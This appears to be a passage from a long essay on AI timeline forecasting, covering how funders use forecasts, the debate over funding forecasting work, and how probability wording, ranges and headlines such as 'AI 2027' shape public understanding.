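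| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built in advance |

The last row depends on forecasting more than it seems to. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before it expands unemployment insurance will be years late, since new programmes need legislation and staff. Somebody has to decide that large job losses are likely enough to justify the cost of building these programmes in advance.

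Adaptable plans also reduce the value of a forecast. Suppose the funder has a third option, grant C, which trains people to evaluate AI systems and does 45 units of good whether or not the capability arrives. At 30%, C beats both A and B. The study still raises the expected good to 50 units, but that is now a gain of 5 units instead of 8. Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting is still useful to adaptable planners because it helps them decide what to watch and when to change course.

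They also recommend conditional questions. For example, an official could ask how a different investment policy or an agreement with another country would change the expected arrival date of AGI. The answers would help her choose between policies, as long as forecasters separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances that lead governments to adopt it.

### Triggers for changing course

A planner who can't tell which scenario she is in can decide in advance which developments would make her reconsider her plans. The RAND review gives two examples: AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

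A good trigger is much more likely to occur in one scenario than in the other. Suppose the first funder can wait a year to see whether AI systems complete projects of several weeks. She thinks there is an 80% chance that they will if the capability is going to arrive by 2032, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they do, her estimate rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and she chooses A. If they don't, it falls to about 10% and she chooses B. Her expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 60 = 57.6, compared with 42 if she chooses B today. But grants made a year later may do less good. If the delay costs more than about 27% of the benefit, she should not wait.

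That drawback could be serious. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. Their first trigger may also be met soon. On METR's latest trend, the time horizon rises from one work week to two in early 2027, probably at a 50% success rate. A planner who adopted this trigger would have to decide whether 50% is enough and whether METR's test tasks count as projects. If she leaves this until the results arrive, people will judge whether AI has met the trigger by whether they want to change course.

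The RAND researchers warn against "trip wires", milestones that automatically trigger a policy. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disputed what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody could have specified in advance.

I think this is right about automatic policies, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A planner could instead commit to a process. For example, an agency could promise that within thirty days of the trigger, a named official with authority over the budget will publish a decision on whether to change the plan, with reasons.

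### Choosing scenarios without probabilities

Planners can't prepare for every scenario, so they have to leave some out. Critics of scenario planning object that planners can't sensibly choose which ones without a view of how likely each is. Calling a scenario "plausible" is still a judgement about its probability, even if it sounds less demanding than saying "20%".

The RAND review, for example, largely assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue. It says that a long stagnation is also plausible, perhaps because of a technical plateau, a shortage of credit or a public backlash, and that this would greatly change the strategic picture, but it does not develop that scenario in detail. An agency that relied on the review would have many ideas about rapid progress and few about what to do if progress stopped. Giving stagnation less attention may be reasonable, but only for someone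 who thinks it less likely or less important than the other scenarios.

Planners can reply that they don't need a precise probability. Suppose a contingency plan costs $200,000 to write and would save $100 million if the scenario happened. It is worth writing if the chance is above 0.2%, so two officials who put the chance at 1% and 30% can agree to write it. They will disagree about whether to spend $20 million on equipment that would bring the same saving, because that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. Scenario planning therefore works best at the early stage, when preparations are cheap, and it becomes harder to plan without probabilities as costs rise.

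Planners can also look for a choice that does reasonably well in every scenario. If half the money does half the good, the funder in the first example could put 37.5% of her budget into grant A and 62.5% into grant B. She would then get

- 0.375 × 100 = 37.5 if the capability arrives, and
- 0.625 × 60 = 37.5 if it does not.

She gets the same result either way, so she doesn't need to know the probability. But if 30% is right, she gives up 4.5 units compared with putting everything into B. That may be acceptable if she can't defend the 30% to her board. She has still assumed that these are the outcomes worth protecting against. If she had divided the money among ten scenarios, including some that hardly anyone expects, she would have less left for the likely ones.

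A common shortcut is to argue that preparing too little for AGI would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. They then use the same kind of argument to defend their own research programme, saying that neglecting forecasting would be far worse than building forecasting systems that turn out to be unnecessary. They may be right, but a funder should ask them to estimate the losses in both cases.

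To shape the future deliberately, people need forecasts of what would happen under each of several policies. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) writes in *From Prediction to Foresight* that predictions often present a fixed future and leave little room to shape it. She prefers "foresight", which explores a range of futures, including unexpected and desirable ones. Her criticism is fair when a forecast gives a single date with no conditions, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that compare policies. She also includes superforecasting and prediction markets among the tools of foresight, so her disagreement with forecasting is smaller than the title suggests.

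### The Future Fund's contest

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities about AI and offered prizes for arguments against them. According to Alex Bates's entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented. It regarded a move to 7% or 35% as large, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

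By publishing these thresholds, the fund showed outsiders which conclusions would affect its grants. Few funders do this. One objection to the contest was that it paid people to argue about the risk when they might have been reducing it. FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed, so nobody found out whether a good essay would have redirected its money.

Bates argued that the average risk was misleading. He used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur. He asked 42 people for the probability of each step. Only 14 of them called themselves even marginally expert, and he acknowledged flaws in his questions. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, slightly above the fund's estimate. But when he modelled the uncertainty about each step, his best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not below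 3%.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%. We don't know which, and we think the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But there are four possible levels of risk:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
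|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% |

There is an even chance the risk is below 1%, but the average is 12.5%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the last row. Multiplying probabilities makes low results common because one unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely.

If a funder has to decide now whether to spend money on reducing the risk, and the benefit is proportional to the risk, the average is the right number to use. If she used Bates's 1.6% instead, she would spend too little. If she can find out more before deciding, the table is far more useful than the average. Suppose a safety project is worth its cost only when the risk is above 10%. She would fund it based on the average of 12.5%, but if she could first learn which row of the table was true, she would cancel it seven times out of eight.

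Bates therefore advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and less on asking when AI will arrive. He thought the best early sign of the level of risk was whether it proves easy to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He did not advise funders to stop working on safety, because he considered 1.6% a serious risk of something so bad.

His result depends on treating the uncertainties about the steps as independent. Suppose the three steps in the example either all have a 10% probability or all have a 90% probability, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control. The average risk is then about 36.5%, almost three times as high, and there is an even chance that the risk is 72.9%. Bates acknowledged that his conclusion needed specific assumptions about the structure of the problem and called for someone with more knowledge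 of AI to test them.

### Grantmakers who forecast their own grants

Coefficient Giving also uses forecasts internally. Its grantmakers often give probabilities for the outcomes of the grants they recommend, so that they can check and improve their judgement. Muehlhauser explained why in 2019, when he found that a funder could learn little about its own long-range forecasts from old ones. Tetlock's early studies came closest to what he wanted, but they covered topics like which party would hold a majority two elections later, or whether a country's defence spending would rise as a share of its budget. Skill at those questions may not carry over to judging whether a research group will produce anything useful. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to keep making long-range forecasts about its own work and to learn from the results.

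Forecasting the results of grants is sensible and takes little effort. Each forecast concerns a real decision the organisation faces. Most grants reach a recognisable result within a few years, so over time a grantmaker can find out how well calibrated she is.

A grantmaker learns much less about the proposals she rejects than about those she funds. If she turns down a project she gave a 20% chance of success, it may never happen, and no one will know whether she was right. She may also influence her forecasting score by helping a project she championed succeed, or by being generous when she judges whether it met its goals. Another member of staff should make that judgement, using criteria written down before the grant begins.

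### The argument over forecasting grants

Funders have also paid for forecasting as a public service. In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, criticized this spending in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and he could find no important decision that had demonstrably gone better as a result.

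Abramovitch compared forecasting with other work the same donors fund. Their money has taken hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and, by his figures, saved about 200,000 lives from malaria. Supporters often defend forecasting as a bet that is unlikely to succeed but would be enormously valuable if it did. Abramovitch replied that a funder who makes such bets has to stop funding the ones that fail. He thinks donors started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, and that they continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of their culture. If it were really useful, he argued, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, not to more platforms and software.

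Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in a *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. After declaring his interest, he wrote that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American national security officials, but that he could not make most of the details public. He also thought forecasting should be compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are spread out and hard to measure. Since governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, he considered it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations to trust.

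Rosenberg conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had shown underwhelming accuracy in forecasting AI benchmark results, and that forecasting research had had far less effect than he had hoped. He thought that the most useful forecasts for decision-makers were often conditional ones, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that prediction markets have no good way to produce them.

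His best public example is Coefficient Giving's decision to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had expected AI systems to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings had played a part in its decision, and cited the tournament when it announced the programme.

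The participants had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but even their slow estimates implied that the benchmarks would soon be useless. Faster progress only made new ones more urgent. A forecast can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right choice, as long as correcting the error would not change the choice. The example can't show how much difference the tournament made. Coefficient Giving might have launched the programme anyway, and Rosenberg claims only that the tournament partly inspired it.

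Others in the discussion questioned whether influence was a benefit. One wrote that if superforecasters underrate the danger of AI, the institute's advice may have made companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that this work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That answers the charge that one group misled the companies, but both groups could still be wrong. Another commenter noted that little of the defence remained without the AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly accepted this.

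I think Abramovitch is right that confidential successes can't support a public case for funding. They can support a private case if the donor sees the evidence, and Rosenberg says the institute shares it with its funders. But the donor then has to judge, without outside criticism, whether its earlier grants to the institute were a mistake. The comparison with hens is less fair. A forecast can do good only through someone else's decision, so its effect on decisions should be measured, even though its results will always be harder to count than cages.

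To estimate what forecasts are worth to an organisation, a commenter connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform suggested starting with the share of its spending that they inform, then estimating how much they improve that spending. If an organisation spends $1 billion a year, and forecasts inform 1% of that and make that part 5% more effective, they are worth $500,000 a year. The improvement in effectiveness is the harder number to obtain. She knew of no randomised trial that had measured it, but was working on one.

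In early 2026 Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million to AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but on February 25 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects. The fund closed on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes, such as the one on transformative AI, so the closure does not mean it concluded that forecasting had failed. Forecasting grants may become easier to judge if forecasters now have to compete for funding with people who propose to reduce AI risks directly.

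AI may also change what is worth funding. Rosenberg expects AI systems to cut the cost of a good forecast by a factor of more than a hundred. A study worth 8 units is a bad purchase at 10 units but an excellent one at 0.1. If forecasts become that cheap, funders would have less reason to pay people to answer routine questions and more reason to fund work on which questions matter to a decision.

### What a programme should tell its funder

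Much of this argument could have been avoided if forecasting programmes had stated at the start what would count as success. A proposal to the funder with the two grants might include these answers:

| The funder asks | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which decision will this serve? | Your choice between grants A and B next March, which should change if the chance of arrival passes 37.5% |
| What does it have to beat? | An extension of the current trend, and a forecast from an AI system that costs almost nothing |
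| How can we check it before 2032? | By its scores on 150 questions that resolve within a year and bear on the capability |
| Who has an interest in the answer? | One of our forecasters works for an AI company, and our institute would receive part of grant A |
| When should you stop paying? | If we do not beat the trend on those questions, or if two years pass and no decision has changed |

A funder who can extend a trend herself should pay forecasters only for what they add to that baseline, and in the 2022 tournament they may have added nothing.

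The number of questions matters because luck can hide a real advantage. Suppose a programme's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the questions are independent, it needs about

(1.645 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 150

questions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With only 20, it would come out behind more than a quarter of the time, and the funder might close a good programme by mistake. Questions about AI tend to go the same way together, so the real number is probably higher.

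Conflicts of interest are not always financial. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Forecasters should also say who decides how each question resolves, and whether anyone on the team has bet on the answer or built a reputation on it. Abramovitch warned people who work in forecasting to assume that they overrate its usefulness, and the same warning applies to a donor who has spent millions on it.

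A funder can easily test whether forecasts change her decisions. Before she reads a forecast, she writes down which grant she would make and how sure she is. After reading it, she writes down what she decided. If the two entries match for all forty decisions she records, she could have made the same grants without the forecasts, even if the forecasts were excellent. If they differ in ten, she can follow those ten grants to see whether the changes were improvements. For small grants, she could also flip a coin to decide whether to read the forecast, then compare how the grants made with and without forecasts turn out.

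## Presenting AI forecasts to the public

Unlike funders, most members of the public never get to question a forecaster before acting on her numbers, and many see only a headline. How they interpret it depends heavily on the wording. Psychologists have studied this mainly with statistics and projections about the climate, the economy and disease.

### What readers understand by "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives each of its probability terms a fixed range. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" means 66–100% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. Other organisations use different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that NATO's "likely" covers 60–90%, so a 95% chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale but not on NATO's.

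*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of four of the IPCC's probability terms on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

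Some participants had the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the probability range next to the term each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". For the most extreme terms, printing the range in the sentence doubled the share of people who understood them as intended. It also made interpretations more similar among speakers of different languages.

Specialists disagree about these words too. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance may seem high to someone deciding whether to ski down a slope.

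In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called it "likely" that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66%, but most of those avalanche forecasters take it to mean half or less. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Because the group gave no number, readers can't tell whether his estimate differs from the group's by five percentage points or by forty.

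The wording of a forecast also affects what readers focus on. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) reported eight experiments with 4,150 people in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, about 800 British participants each read one of four versions of a projection, estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it, and reported whether it made them think of the event happening or not happening.

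| Wording | Scientists who would agree | Readers who thought of it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

The differences arise even though people read similar probabilities into the words. In another of the experiments, participants thought "unlikely" meant about 24% and "a small possibility" about 19%. But when asked to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those given "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those given "a small possibility". In an earlier computer game, players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". Juanchich points out in the University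 of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) that communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise.

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI. "Experts think extinction unlikely" and "experts see a small chance of extinction" are both fair summaries, but the first sounds like reassurance and the second like a warning. Giving the number does not make the sentence neutral, since the 10–33% version drew attention to the event about as strongly as "a small probability" did. A journalist could give both the 3% chance that extinction happens and the 97% chance that it doesn't.

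The wording may matter less for claims as extreme as extinction. Juanchich and colleagues found that wording affected perceived consensus less when a projection went beyond what readers already expected.

### What a range does to trust

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The text on unemployment, for instance, put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust,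 on a seven-point scale, was:

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a general statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust for the range was not statistically significant here. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found that ranges reduced trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the general statement reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a live article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who read that it was between 3.7% and 4.1% found it less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but did not trust it measurably less.

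Those figures described the past or present, which people may judge differently from forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the two during the pandemic. In the study, 2,309 people in Britain saw either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast of 591 a day for the coming week. Adding the forecast's range, 371 to 1,081, had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the people behind it. A general statement of uncertainty again made people trust the number less.

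A forecast for next week is very different from a forecast for 2050, and other studies suggest that showing uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary reduced trust in the information in Norway, though not significantly in the United States. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. If so, AI forecasters have an incentive to publish narrower ranges than they believe are justified.

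Readers can also trust a range without noticing how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A reader might therefore find "between 2039 and 2065" about as informative as "between 2049 and 2055". A writer can help by adding that someone who is 22 in 2026 would be 35 at the start of the first range and 61 at the end. Writing "an estimated 2050" would not help, because participants who saw "estimated" before a number found it no less certain than those who saw the number alone.

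### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

A single year in a title leaves out the range, and readers also have to guess what kind of estimate it is. The year in *AI 2027* was Daniel Kokotajlo's mode (his most likely year), not his median. An imaginary forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15% | 15% |
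| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 16% | 51% |
| 2029 | 9% | 60% |
| 2030 | 7% | 67% |
| Later or never | 33% | – |

This forecaster's mode is 2027 and median is 2028. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 65% chance that AI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

When "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, its first footnote gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028. The group had considered setting the scenario a year later to match, but decided that this would take a lot of work and barely change the implications. None of the authors had a median of 2027 at publication, and one co-author's median for AGI was 2031.

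A story has to be set in some year, and the mode is a defensible choice. But hundreds of thousands of people visited the website within weeks, and many others must have heard only the title. People could easily take 2027 as the date by which the authors expected superhuman AI.

That misunderstanding affected later news coverage. After the group published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in this and other articles. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that four newspapers had compared the group's old mode with a new median. They had also implied that the default forecast on the new model's website was Kokotajlo's, when it used Eli Lifland's settings.

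Comparing a mode with a median can exaggerate a delay. Suppose the imaginary forecaster moves every probability in the table one year later. Her mode moves from 2027 to 2028, and her median from 2028 to 2029. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will announce a delay of two years.

The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings, and published a history of its forecasts that defines the modal year and the median separately. These were good corrections, but a subtitle saying that the authors' medians were later than the scenario's timeline would have prevented much of the confusion.

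### The condition missing from "AGI by 2050"

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's text states this condition clearly, but the heading above it refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A newspaper could easily shorten that to "Experts expect AGI by 2050".

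Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If that chance rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2058. Omitting the condition therefore makes the 50% date seem about eight years earlier than it is.

The 40% is only an illustration, because the two medians may come from different people. Take an imaginary panel of three:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
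|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carla | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall forecasts is 27%. With other answers, that median could be above 40%. To report the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

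A short headline also leaves out the definition of AGI. The institute requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, so an AI that could do everyone's desk job at ten times the cost would not count.

The range from 2039 to 2065 may be too narrow as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The published range seems to describe only the experts' own uncertainty. If both sources contribute equally to this forecast, a range covering both would be about √2 times as wide, or 37 years instead of 26.

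### From plateau to dramatic acceleration

The *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders commissioned after a summit in 2023, avoids a single date altogether. Its executive summary, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030:

- It could slow or plateau, for example because of a shortage of data or energy.
- It could continue at its current rate.
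- It could accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

The summary gives no probabilities for these paths. This is understandable, because a single set of numbers might have given a false impression of agreement. The document was written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, both deny that anyone has justified a probability of AI catastrophe.

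But almost any outcome will fit one of the three paths, so nobody will be able to score the forecast in 2030. The summary also hides important disagreements. A contributor who gives the paths chances of 10%, 80% and 10% and another who gives them 30%, 30% and 40% could both sign it. A government that would make emergency preparations if the chance of dramatic acceleration were above 20% would do so on the second contributor's numbers but not on the first's. Readers who see three options without numbers may also assume they are about equally likely.

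Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. To choose, policymakers need at least a rough idea of how likely each path is. The next edition of the report could ask every contributor for three probabilities, one for each path, and publish the median and the middle half of the answers. Readers would see the typical view and the extent of disagreement, and no contributor would have to endorse anyone else's number. The writers would first have to define the paths, perhaps by how fast a named measure grows, so that people could later tell which one had happened.

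### Vivid stories and their probabilities

Scenarios are easier to remember than a table of probabilities, and they can show how one event might lead to another. A vice president who says he has read *AI 2027* might not have read a paper on time horizons. But each added detail makes a scenario less probable, because more has to happen for it to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

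Adding detail to a forecast can't make it more likely, but readers often feel that it does. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

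Belsunces Gonçalves has a related worry about AGI. He argues that imagined technologies are easier to produce than facts, and that people often use them as facts. Scenario writers can reduce this risk by giving the probability of the main event separately from the story, so that readers don't have to judge how likely the event is by how convincing the story feels.

### What a public forecast should state

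Each of these misunderstandings points to something that a forecaster should publish:

- *The event*, defined closely enough for strangers to agree on whether it has happened, with a number for its probability.
- *The condition*, such as AGI arriving before 2100 or nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The second matters especially for a warning, which may itself lead to a slowdown.
- *The spread*, and whether it shows one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.
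- *The method*, including whether a date is a mode or a median, and whether panelists predicted the event or each other's opinions.
- *The forecaster's record and interests*. A company that promises AGI at some vague later date can raise money on the promise long before anyone can check it.
- *Earlier versions*, using the same statistic each time.

Showing earlier versions of a forecast helps because the latest change alone can mislead. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that everyone it tracked who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, though only one of them had done so during 2025. Someone who saw only the 2026 revisions might have mistaken a partial reversal for a steady trend.

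No headline has room for all six, so the most important ones have to come first. Editors shorten headlines and readers forget the ends of sentences, so what remains after a cut should still be true. Here is the panel's forecast rewritten on that principle:

> Typical expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050
>
> The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on AI and its effects in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI on the market that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Most of the panel would also have to agree that AGI exists. If it does arrive this century, the typical expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Individual experts disagree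 widely. Before the survey closed, one measure of AI's abilities had nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026. The institute depends on donors, some of whom also fund work on AI risk. Since mid-2025, its experts have slightly raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040.

The new headline is still accurate if an editor cuts it after "2100". "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would mislead anyone who read no further, however careful the article was. Most readers probably want to know the overall chance of AGI by 2050, but the new headline leaves it out because nobody can calculate it from the two medians.
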